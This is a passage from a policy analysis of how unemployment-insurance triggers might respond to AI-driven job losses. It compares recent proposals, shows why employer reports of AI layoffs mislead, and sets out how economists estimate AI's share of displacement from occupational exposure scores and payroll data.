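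OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, from April 2026, proposes cash, training and wage insurance that expand when "AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds". This trigger depends on AI being the cause, but the paper names neither a statistic nor a level. In the same month, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores proposed an "AI Dividend", also linked to AI.

| Proposal | Measured variable | Threshold | What it switches on | Does the cause matter? |
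|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act (2025) | State or national TUR, rise in national TUR, or state insured rate | 5.5% TUR, a rise of 0.5 points, or 5% insured rate | 13 extra weeks of UI, rising in tiers to 52 | No |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (draft, October 2026) | Unemployment rate | 8.5% for the longest benefits | Up to 52 weeks of UI, plus Transition Wages during retraining | Only for Transition Wages |
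| Schatz plan (reported March 2026) | Unemployment rate | 5.5% for two quarters | Federal support for state and local hiring | Not in the trigger |
| Anthropic's tiers (June 2026) | Unemployment rate | About 5%, about 10%, above historical peaks | Wage insurance and training, then longer UI, then lasting income support | Only for aid to particular industries |
| OpenAI's adaptive safety nets (April 2026) | "AI-driven disruption" | None named | Cash, training and wage insurance | Yes |

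Wyden and Anthropic both offer their proposals as responses to AI, but their main triggers don't test whether AI caused the job losses. OpenAI's proposal includes such a test in principle, but no agency could run a programme on it without first choosing a threshold and a statistic, and choosing the statistic is the hard part of designing an AI-specific trigger. Leaving these choices open is understandable, since OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

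### Need, attribution and narrow eligibility

The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* proposes to reduce the harm of losing a job "for any reason". Suppose software replaces one insurance clerk, and another loses her job because her employer moves the work abroad. Both have rent to pay, and neither is likely to get her old job back. It would be hard to justify giving longer benefits only to the clerk replaced by software.

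A worker whose job has gone for good needs different help from one whose employer will rehire in the spring. That difference depends on whether the loss is permanent, and a clerk whose job moved abroad has lost it just as permanently as one replaced by AI. A designer could test for permanence directly, for instance by measuring how long people from an occupation stay unemployed.

A more practical objection is that job losses can be hard to attribute to a single cause. In the earlier invented example, an insurer with 100 claims clerks adopted software that let 70 do the work of 100. Suppose the insurer also loses a fifth of its business in the same year. It now needs 56 clerks (100 × 0.8 × 0.7), so it cuts 44 jobs, and there is no obvious way to divide those between the software and the lost business.

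If the software is counted first, it removed 30 of the 100 jobs, and the loss of business removed another 14. If the loss of business is counted first, it removed 20 jobs, and the software removed 24 of the remaining 80. AI's share of the 44 lost jobs is therefore either 68 or 55 percent, depending on the order. Better records would not settle which figure to use, because the facts are not in dispute. A statute would have to choose a convention for dividing the losses, and that choice could determine whether benefits were triggered.

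An aggregate trigger, however, needs only a rough total, not a judgment on every insurer. If AI displaced several million people, the total would pass a threshold of half a million under either convention. Delay may also matter less when job losses last, since many of the displaced would still be looking for work when the estimate arrived. But a clerk in Florida with 12 weeks of benefits could exhaust them long before then. A trigger that works only once displacement is obvious also loses much of the advantage of acting automatically, because Congress could see the problem by then.

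Narrow programmes also miss people. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects to the expanded support OpenAI envisages for workers affected by "industry-specific displacement". It compares this support with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a lapsed federal programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, which had restrictive eligibility rules, and urges Congress to avoid anything similar.

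The comparison is a good reason not to make each worker or industry prove that AI was responsible, but a weaker reason to reject an AI-specific trigger. If national AI displacement triggered longer benefits for everyone on UI, the clerk whose job had gone abroad would get the same extra weeks as the clerk replaced by software.

A worse problem is that an AI-specific trigger could fail in a recession. At 9 percent unemployment, more than 15 million people would be out of work. If officials estimated that weak demand caused most of the job losses, a stabilizer that relied on AI attribution alone would pay nothing extra, even if the estimate were correct. The estimate could also be badly wrong if firms used the recession to automate, because the layoffs would look like an ordinary response to falling sales.

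GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* warns legislators that overreacting to the fear of AI job losses could misallocate resources, while underpreparing could leave workers without support. A cause-blind trigger partly limits both risks. If AI takes few jobs, the new rule will still be useful in the next recession, and if AI takes many, the benefits will start without an argument over statistics. The drawback is that the government would also pay for longer benefits in recessions unrelated to AI. How much of that spending is new depends on what Congress would have voted for anyway.

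### Losses that national unemployment can hide

A trigger that ignores the cause of unemployment may never activate in response to AI displacement if the losses are concentrated, because 500,000 more unemployed people would raise the national rate by only about 0.3 points. With the rate at 4.0 percent, as in November 2026, about 2.6 million more people would have to be unemployed before it reached the 5.5 percent threshold in the 2025 bill.

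Gradual job losses would also delay a response. If unemployment started at 4.0 percent and rose 0.4 points a year, the bill's Sahm-style test would not trigger, and the 5.5 percent test would trigger only in the fourth year. Many of the people displaced at the start would have used up their regular benefits years earlier.

The bill could also end benefits too soon. Suppose unemployment climbs quickly from 4.0 to 5.0 percent and stays there because AI has removed jobs that do not return. The Sahm-style test starts extended benefits at about 4.5 percent. They end only when the average has fallen for at least two consecutive months, is below 5.5 percent, and is less than 1.5 points above its level when the test first started benefits. At 5.0 percent the last two conditions already hold, so two small consecutive dips would end the extension with unemployment still about a point above its starting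 level. If the rate had settled at 6.0 percent instead, the level test would have kept 13 extra weeks available indefinitely, because it has no look-back.

A designer can fix some of these weaknesses without determining whether AI caused the job losses. Applying the test to a smaller area would help with concentrated losses. In a hypothetical state with a labour force of two million and 4.0 percent unemployment, 30,000 more jobless people would be enough to raise the rate to 5.5 percent. If the affected workers are spread thinly across the country, the test could instead cover an occupation and open benefits whenever joblessness among its former workers rose sharply for any reason.

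An occupational test would miss graduates who have never worked, because the household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. It would also miss the pay cut of the clerk who now earns $700 a week, and its data for small occupations would be noisy. An AI measure could in principle include the graduates and the clerk, but only if someone could estimate how many hires AI prevented and how much of a pay cut it caused.

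For some of them, a benefit that needs no trigger is the better remedy. The 2025 bill includes a Jobseeker Allowance of $250 a week, generally for 26 weeks, for unemployed people whom regular UI does not cover or pays very little. According to the Office of Sen. Bennet, it would reach self-employed people and those entering the labour force for the first time. The graduates whom the insurer never hired could claim it with national unemployment at 4 percent, without anyone having to show that AI was the reason. Anthropic's first tier would also offer wage insurance before unemployment had risen, which would help the clerk on $700.

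So concentration is mainly an argument for measuring smaller groups and filling the gaps in UI. It supports an AI-specific trigger only if those measures are too costly to offer in normal times or the local and occupational figures prove too unreliable to use.

### Different help and charging AI companies

Displaced workers may also need something other than more weeks of UI, as Equitable Growth argues. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the government can withdraw support, from a lasting fall in the demand for human labour. It warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting fall worse by tying income more tightly to employment.

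Here it does help to know the cause, because it helps predict whether a laid-off worker will find similar work. If an insurer cuts clerks after losing a large customer, a competitor has gained that customer and may be hiring. If it cuts them because cheap software does the work, every other insurer can buy the same software, and a laid-off clerk's chances of being hired elsewhere are likely to fall before occupational statistics show it. An official who knew this could offer the clerk retraining in the first month of unemployment instead of the tenth.

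That is probably the best reason for measuring AI displacement. But it matters much more for choosing which help to offer than for deciding whether to open general benefits. Attributing a job loss to AI also doesn't guarantee that the loss is permanent, since the insurer might rehire if the software worked less well than expected. The designer would still want to know whether vacancies in the occupation were disappearing.

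Supporters of AI-specific programmes also argue that the companies that profit should pay. The Office of Sen. Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects endorsements of a bill that would tax the technology industry to help workers. In one endorsement, the civil rights leader Al Sharpton says that companies profiting from AI "have an obligation to the workers that technology displaces". But he also praises the bill for strengthening the safety net for people who lose work through no fault of their own, many of whom lose it for reasons unrelated to AI.

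The tax and the trigger can be separate. Wyden paired his draft with an excise tax on data centre operators to fund help for workers. The government could collect this tax without knowing how many jobs AI had displaced. In an August white paper, the Senate Finance Committee (2026) expects it to fall most heavily on the largest cloud computing companies. Anthropic lists levies on AI use as a possibility for its third tier, along with "digital dividends", an idea it takes from the economist Ioana Marinescu.

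The charge would be crude. A data centre operator would owe the tax even if its customers displaced no one, and the insurer that dismissed its clerks would pay only if the operator passed the tax on in its prices. This will not satisfy someone who believes that each company should pay for the jobs it eliminates, but neither would an AI-specific trigger, which would produce only a national or regional total. To bill the insurer, the government would have to attribute job losses company by company, and every company billed would have a reason to contest the result.

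### Letting an AI measure add to general benefits

A trigger can use an estimate of AI displacement without depending on it. In an intermediate design, general labour market conditions trigger the benefits, and evidence of AI displacement can only increase them or bring them forward. Every eligible worker would receive the basic extension when unemployment was high. If the AI measure were also high, the government would add more weeks, a training allowance or other support. Alternatively, a high AI measure would lower the unemployment rate at which the basic extension began.

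This design limits the damage from errors in the AI measure. If the measure misses real displacement in a recession, workers lose the supplement but keep the basic extension. If it wrongly indicates displacement, the government overpays, but only by the amount of the supplement or the cost of starting early. The government could therefore use a new and imperfect statistic sooner than it could safely rely on that statistic alone. GovAI suggests that policymakers design labour policies they can scale with AI's effects, and this is one way to do that.

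The 2025 bill already contains a mechanism of this kind, though not for AI. If national unemployment is rising fast enough to meet the Sahm-style test, and the unemployment rate in a state or the country is at least 5.5 percent, the basic extension doubles from 13 weeks to 26. A drafter could replace the Sahm-style test with an AI measure. The only other change needed is to prevent the AI measure from opening benefits by itself, which the Sahm-style test can do.

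Two of the AI proposals come close to the version that adds benefits. Anthropic's second tier combines longer UI for everyone with targeted assistance for industries facing acute displacement by AI, though only at about 10 percent unemployment. Wyden's draft combines longer general benefits with Transition Wages, but its AI test applies to the individual worker, which brings back the problem of proving why she lost her job. A trigger based on an aggregate measure could instead offer the same supplement to everyone who qualified for the basic extension, which would cost more but require far less paperwork.

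Canada's response to American tariffs in 2025 resembles the version that brings benefits forward, and workers did not have to show that they had lost their jobs because of tariffs. But the government decided to act, whereas an automatic stabilizer would need a measure of AI displacement to replace that judgment.

The intermediate design can fail the people whom an AI-specific trigger is meant to help. If AI eliminates an occupation while unemployment stays at 4 percent, the basic extension does not begin, so the displaced workers get no supplement. Lowering the unemployment threshold helps them only if it falls far enough, and if it falls to the current rate, the payments again depend entirely on the AI measure. A small supplement may not pay for much retraining, but if it were worth more than the basic extension, most of the money would depend on the AI estimate, and employers, states and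 claimants would have strong reasons to dispute it.

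## Counting AI layoffs from what employers report

Even an AI measure that only adds to general benefits needs an estimate of job losses from AI. The most direct way to get one is to ask employers how many people they have laid off because of it. An outplacement firm, several states, the Census Bureau and regional Federal Reserve banks already collect some form of this information, but their results differ widely. In the best-known national count, employers attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025, while no company that filed a layoff notice in New York State blamed AI or automation in the first year the state asked.

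### Announced job cuts

The national count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts US employers announce and sorts them by the reason given. Its researchers take these reasons from sources such as public statements and government filings, according to HR Dive, so employers are not all answering the same question.

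Challenger, Gray & Christmas began tracking AI as a reason for job cuts in 2023. Employers cited it for 12,742 cuts in 2024, according to IANS's *AI becomes top cause of US job cuts in 2026* (2026), and for 4.5 percent of all announced cuts in 2025, according to Challenger's *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* (2026). Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21 percent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. It adds that these figures record employers' stated reasons, which nobody has verified.

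The monthly figures swing widely:

| Month | Announced cuts | Cuts citing AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 35,553 | 142 | 0.4% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Averaging over three months, as the Sahm rule does, would not smooth this out. Employers cited AI for about 75,000 cuts from March through May 2026, and for fewer than 9,000 from August through October.

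One company may explain much of the November jump. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and 15,790 in Ohio, up from 1,380. Cincinnati-based Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, citing AI as one reason. If its plan accounts for most of the Ohio figure, as seems likely, many of the jobs counted that month will not disappear for years.

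An announcement of job cuts is a poor guide to whether or when workers will need benefits. CME Group (2026) warns that Challenger's report does not separate near-term cuts from distant ones, or layoffs from jobs that a company plans to leave unfilled when people leave. The report also omits jobs that a company eliminates in small batches over a longer period.

### Mass-layoff notices

Legally required layoff notices are closer to real separations. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more at one site. New York's version applies to employers with at least 50 employees, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025), and generally requires 90 days' notice.

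In March 2025, New York's labor department added a question to its layoff notice form about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that answers yes must name the technology. A little more than a year later, National Law Review found that over 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported none in December.

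That is hard to reconcile with the tens of thousands of cuts that employers nationwide were publicly linking to AI. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, attributes the mismatch to a lack of guidance about what counts and whether employers have to answer. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the checkbox as mandatory, so some employers may misunderstand the requirement. A company that expects AI to take over the work next year might also leave the box blank in good faith, because no technology has replaced anyone yet.

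The law's thresholds also exclude some layoffs at larger firms. In New York, a layoff counts only if it affects at least 250 full-time workers, or at least 25 who make up at least 33 percent of the site's staff. Suppose the 100 claims clerks in the earlier invented example are everyone the insurer employs at a site in New York. The insurer could dismiss 30 of them without filing a notice. If it cut 44 because it had also lost business, it would have to file a notice in New York but not under federal law.

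Connecticut followed with a disclosure rule that took effect in October 2026. California's will take effect in July 2027, when the state must also begin publishing quarterly summaries of technological displacement. California left its coverage thresholds unchanged (Littler, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, 2026).

New York's legislature has passed a bill that could cover more than layoffs. It would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The bill's sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in late August, as the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) shows.

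### Surveys of firms

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers nearly all nonfarm businesses with employees, including the small firms that layoff notices miss. The Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses, divides them into six panels, and asks each business to respond every 12 weeks for a year (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). It publishes results every two weeks. A longer set of AI questions, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026, drew about 117,000 responses, a response rate of around 10 percent.

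In that supplement, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, and only 2 percent reported that AI had reduced their employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also finds that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in it, were more likely to report a reduction. If that pattern holds, the 2 percent share could rise as firms use AI more, but a correlation at one point in time doesn't show that it will.

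The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks more directly about layoffs and hiring, but only once a year and only in New York and northern New Jersey. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 4 percent of service firms that used AI had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1 percent a year earlier. No manufacturer reported such layoffs.

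Hiring changed at many more firms. About 15 percent of the service firms using AI had hired fewer people because of it, and 13 percent had hired more. The two shares are close, but the numbers of jobs involved may not be, since one firm might hire two AI specialists while another leaves 200 clerical posts unfilled.

Neither survey shows how many people lost work to AI, the total a trigger needs, because a firm that cuts three jobs gives the same answer as one that cuts 3,000. The surveys also define AI use differently. The New York Fed found that 61 percent of service firms in its region used AI, more than three times the national share in the Census survey. Differences in region and industry explain some of that gap, but a change in survey wording alone could affect a trigger based on either figure.

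Firms' forecasts are even less reliable. In the New York Fed's 2025 survey, 13 percent of service firms using AI expected it to lead to layoffs within six months. About as many had expected this in 2024, according to Quartz's *Fed finds AI isn't rapidly replacing jobs yet*, but only 1 percent reported any such layoffs in 2025. The comparison is slightly inexact because the 2025 question covered the six months before the survey, while the 2024 forecast was for an earlier period. But a trigger based on expected layoffs would probably have started benefits far too soon.

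Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Leads to Retraining, not Replacing, Workers* (2025) cites a Dallas Fed finding that 10 percent of business executives said AI had decreased their need for workers. A firm can need fewer workers without laying any off, so this figure is compatible with the low layoff rates in New York.

### Federal reporting bills

Two bills in Congress would give the federal government better information about AI layoffs. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner's AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs and job displacement to the Labor Department every quarter. The department would compile the data into a public report, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). Three House members introduced a version in June 2026,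 and the legislation was still pending in December.

A mandatory quarterly count would be clearly better than press announcements, since every covered company would have to answer and the department could follow up. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the House sponsors, says the data would also cover hiring shifts. But a law limited to major companies would miss small firms.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, focuses on federal statistics. It would add questions about AI to existing surveys, create a research hub in the Labor Department and have the department monitor how workers move between jobs that AI affects. Companies could volunteer data on their use of AI, but would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. According to CQ Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), Banks introduced the bill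 in December 2025, and he and Hickenlooper were still seeking support for it at a Senate subcommittee hearing in July 2026.

GovAI counted six bills on AI's labour market effects in the year to mid-March 2026, including these two. Some of the bills require layoffs to be attributed to AI, and GovAI questions whether anyone can do this reliably. At the July hearing, Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked Congress for standard definitions. These would make employers' answers easier to compare, but an employer with several reasons for a layoff would still have to decide how much of it to attribute to AI.

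### Honest reports that still mislead

In the invented example, the insurer cut 44 jobs because of both new software and lost business, and AI's share was either 24 or 30. If the insurer could give only one reason, it would have to report either 44 AI layoffs or none. New York's checkbox records only whether technology contributed, so a truthful insurer would tick it, and anyone adding up the notices would attribute all 44 jobs to AI.

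A survey could ask for a percentage instead, but the answer would still depend on what the employer can see. An insurer that uses no AI may lose customers to a cheaper rival that does. If it then lays off clerks, it will truthfully blame the lost business. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) makes the general point that a company's need for workers depends partly on the technology its customers, suppliers and competitors adopt.

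The same publication gives a precedent from the early 2000s, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked employers the cause of every mass layoff that led to at least 50 unemployment insurance (UI) claims. From 2004 through 2011, employers reported laying off an average of 11,000 workers a year because they were moving work abroad. Economists later linked rising imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year.

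The two figures measure different things, so the employers may have reported honestly. A factory that closed because its customers had switched to Chinese goods had not moved any work abroad. But a stabilizer for trade-related job losses that relied on those reports would have missed most of the losses. Employer reports could miss AI displacement in the same way, when a firm cuts jobs because it has lost customers to competitors that use AI.

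Employers are also unlikely to report people they never hired. If the insurer shrinks from 100 clerks to 70 by not replacing those who leave, it files no layoff notice and has no reason to announce the reduction. This omission could be large. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, told the July hearing that the data on young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fit slower hiring better than layoffs. She added that part of that slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out.

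### AI washing

Some employers may exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, which critics call AI washing. Investors may be happier to hear that a company is automating than that its sales are slowing or that it hired too many people. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that companies often blame AI in the headline but say in the details, "We expect that AI will cover this work." He thinks they are hoping for a change that has not happened.

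Cappelli also says that companies once announced layoffs to lift their share prices, until investors noticed that many of the layoffs never took place. This precedent makes the motive credible, but it does not show how many of today's AI claims are false.

Employers may have started to blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and the national totals are compatible with this. Cuts that employers attributed to AI rose by 160 percent in the first eleven months of 2026, while all announced cuts fell by 41 percent. Much of the overall fall followed the huge federal layoffs of 2025, but announced cuts outside government also fell by more than a fifth. The totals would also fit a real increase in AI layoffs alongside a decline in other kinds.

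Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, says in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that employment statistics show no sign of AI taking over jobs on a large scale. She is right about mass replacement, but these statistics cannot show whether employers are exaggerating, because the cuts they report are too few to change the national figures noticeably. Even if all 142,393 cuts had already happened and everyone affected were still unemployed, they would have raised the national unemployment rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

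Other employers may instead hide AI's role. The Congressional Research Service suggests that they may want to avoid resistance from staff or a tax on AI. In the first half of 2025, Challenger found only 75 cuts that employers explicitly blamed on AI, but 20,000 that they blamed on technology more broadly. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, suspected that some companies were using "technological update" to describe AI layoffs. Nearly all of that year's AI count therefore came in the second half, and some of the increase may have come from employers changing how they described layoffs.

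So employers both over-report and under-report AI layoffs, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A company has more reason to mention AI to shareholders than on a state labor department form, which may explain some of the difference between Challenger's count and New York's zero.

### Using employer reports in a trigger

Employer reports are most useful as an early warning. A layoff notice arrives two or three months before the jobs end, before anyone affected has claimed unemployment benefits. If several insurance companies in one city filed notices citing AI, the state could contact their clerks, check whether other insurance companies were still hiring, and ask statisticians for a fuller estimate. A false warning would waste some staff time. The reports could also prompt officials to prepare a benefit expansion, as long as payments could not begin until another measure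 confirmed the job losses.

Officials could also use the reports to check statistical estimates of AI displacement. If an estimate based on occupations showed heavy losses among claims clerks while insurers reported none, officials would have reason to examine both. The Census Bureau can link its survey answers to each firm's employment record over time. Analysts could then see whether firms that reported AI-related reductions had shrunk, and whether they had shrunk more than similar firms that reported none. Palagashvili proposed this kind of link in a recommendation to the Senate. It would expose companies that claimed cuts they never made, though it would not prove that AI caused any difference between the two groups of firms.

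These reports alone should not determine payments. Suppose a benefit supplement were paid whenever employers cited AI for at least 20,000 job cuts in a month. Based on Challenger's figures, it would have been paid in May 2026, not paid from August through October, and paid again in November, possibly because of one company's plan for 2030. Based on New York's notices, no one would ever have been paid under the same rule. Employers gave all these answers when no benefits depended on them, so the figures would probably become less reliable if benefits did.

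## Estimating AI's share of job losses from labour statistics

A government can also estimate AI displacement without asking employers why they cut jobs. Economists score each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work AI can do or already does. They then compare workers in more and less exposed occupations, before and after AI spread. If the more exposed workers did worse than past experience would predict, the extra loss is the estimate of AI's effect. This method can pick up losses that no employer has linked to AI. But the estimate will also include the effects of anything else that hurt exposed occupations at about the same time, unless economists find a way to remove them.

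### Scoring occupations

Exposure scores usually start from O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in about 800 occupations. In one common score, which Eloundou and colleagues first published in 2023, a task gets 1 if a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could let a worker finish it in half the time. It gets 0.5 if that would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.

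Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, propose scoring occupations by observed use of AI. Both work for Anthropic, and they rely on records of how people use its AI model, Claude. A task counts only if a language model could speed it up and people already use Claude for it often enough at work. It gets full weight if Claude does it alone and half weight if Claude helps a person do it. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

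These invented figures score an insurance company's claims clerks both ways:

| Task | Share of working time | What AI could do | Observed use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data from forms | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Drafting letters | 30% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Talking to customers by phone | 20% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score for the occupation | | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Scores for what AI could do can be much higher than scores for what it is used to do. According to Anthropic, language models could speed up 94 percent of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed use covers only 33 percent. Legal restrictions, missing software and the need for a person to check the output all limit use. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of Claude doing it.

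A score based on what AI could do may flag jobs that are in no danger. An earlier attempt to identify which American jobs firms could move abroad rated about a quarter of them as at risk, but a decade later most of those jobs had kept growing. Observed use of AI is closer to actual substitution. But Anthropic's records leave out work done with other companies' AI, so an occupation's score could rise just because its employers switched to Claude. A government that wanted to include observed use in a trigger would need data from several AI companies.

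Exposure scores also go out of date. The Eloundou ratings reflect the models of early 2023, and an occupation that had low exposure then may belong in the exposed group now. An agency would have to update the scores, but it should do so before looking at the job figures. If it classed occupations as exposed because they had shrunk, it would find an AI effect even if AI had caused none of the losses.

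So far, the choice of score has mattered less than these differences suggest. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) repeated their analysis with five alternative measures. Under each one, employment of workers aged 22–25 fell by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

### From a comparison to a number of people

Suppose unemployment rises from 2.5 to 4.1 percent among people whose last job was in an occupation exposed to AI, and from 5.0 to 6.0 percent among everyone else. (These figures are invented.) The increases are 1.6 and 1.0 percentage points, and the simplest version of the difference-in-differences method would attribute the 0.6-point gap between them to AI.

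This assumes that without AI, unemployment would have risen by the same amount in both groups. But if most exposed workers have office jobs, an ordinary downturn may hit them less hard. Suppose the record of past downturns shows that unemployment in exposed occupations normally rises 0.6 points for each point elsewhere. (That this equals the raw gap is a coincidence.) Then the excess is

1.6 − (0.6 × 1.0) = 1.0 percentage point.

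If 40 million people work in exposed occupations and 1% of them become unemployed, those 400,000 people add about 0.24 percentage points to the unemployment rate in a national labour force of 170 million.

The estimate depends heavily on how unemployment in exposed occupations is assumed to move with unemployment elsewhere. If it usually rises 0.8 points for each point elsewhere, the estimate drops to 320,000 people, and if it usually rises one point for each point elsewhere, the estimate is 240,000. An analyst might instead assume that unemployment in both groups normally rises by the same proportion. It rose by a fifth elsewhere, so it would have gone from 2.5 to 3.0 percent in exposed occupations. The actual rate was 1.1 points higher than that, equivalent to 440,000 people.

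Downturns affect different groups of workers, so past ones do not show which assumption is right. In the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among workers less exposed to AI, who were more likely to have in-person jobs. A recession that began in banking or software would probably follow a different pattern.

The estimate of 400,000 covers only the extra people out of work at one moment. AI may have displaced many more workers, because those who have found another job, even at lower pay, no longer count as unemployed. In the example, the data also do not show which 400,000 of the 1.64 million unemployed people from exposed occupations lost their jobs to AI.

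### Separating AI from other causes

The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues is the most useful guide to rival explanations because it tests so many of them. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the 40 percent of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

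A recession also raises unemployment in less exposed occupations, so comparing them with more exposed ones removes most of its effect. The adjustment in the example above accounts for groups that normally react differently to a recession. But exposed workers might also be concentrated in firms struggling for other reasons, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. Young workers in exposed jobs still did worse, but the precision of the estimates varied with the sample, and the results shifted when the researchers improved how they matched job titles to occupations.

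The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but higher rates don't seem to explain the gap. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and controlling for this sensitivity barely changes the estimate. The control is imperfect because it relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects the production of goods. The timing is better evidence against this explanation, since the gap kept widening after rates had stabilized and then fallen.

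**Earlier over-hiring.** Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Excluding computer occupations leaves the estimate essentially unchanged, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. The wider pandemic boom in exposed occupations does explain part of the decline. Relative to the least exposed jobs, employment of young workers in the most exposed ones rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The end of the boom accounts for the first 13 points of that fall, but the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, so over-hiring cannot be the whole explanation.

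**Tax changes.** From 2022, US firms could no longer deduct research costs, including software development, in the year they spent the money. This may have discouraged them from hiring programmers. Analysts can again test for this by leaving out computer occupations and technology firms. A tax change that affected other employers would need its own control, such as each industry's research spending.

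**Offshoring and remote work.** A job that people can do from home may also be one they can do from another country or with AI. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) describes the same overlap in France. One check is to look at exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in these jobs also weakened. However, Lambert and Schindler found in online professional profiles and job postings that remote work explained a significant part of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce that result in their own data, so differences between the datasets may explain the disagreement.

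**Imports.** Foreign goods compete mainly with factories, while AI exposure is highest in office work, so the two overlap less than AI and remote work do. They can still coincide, as when a manufacturer that loses sales to imports dismisses its accounts clerks. Comparing occupations within one firm or industry helps separate the two effects, because lost sales affect both factory and office staff, though not necessarily equally.

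The table gives the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in firms that ADP has covered since 2018:

| Control added | Relative change, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 points |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −15.2 points |
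| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | −8.0 points |

Education is the most important control. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI. In that case, −9 is the better estimate. But AI may be especially good at what people learn from books and formal courses. If so, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and −18 is the better estimate. The data are not sufficient to determine which explanation is right, and with all three controls the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. An agency running a trigger would have to choose a specification in advance, and that choice could halve the estimate.

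### Why AI is harder to isolate than Chinese imports

Economists have separated one large economic shock from everything around it fairly convincingly. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson did so for Chinese imports in *The China Syndrome* (2013), by comparing places instead of occupations. They divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and worked out how exposed each one was from the industries it already had. In an invented example, imports of Chinese furniture rise by $5,000 for each American furniture worker. A town where 20 percent of workers make furniture then has an exposure of $1,000 per worker, and a town where 1 percent do has an exposure of $50. For all industries together, the measure is

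exposure of a place = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in Chinese imports per US worker in that industry).

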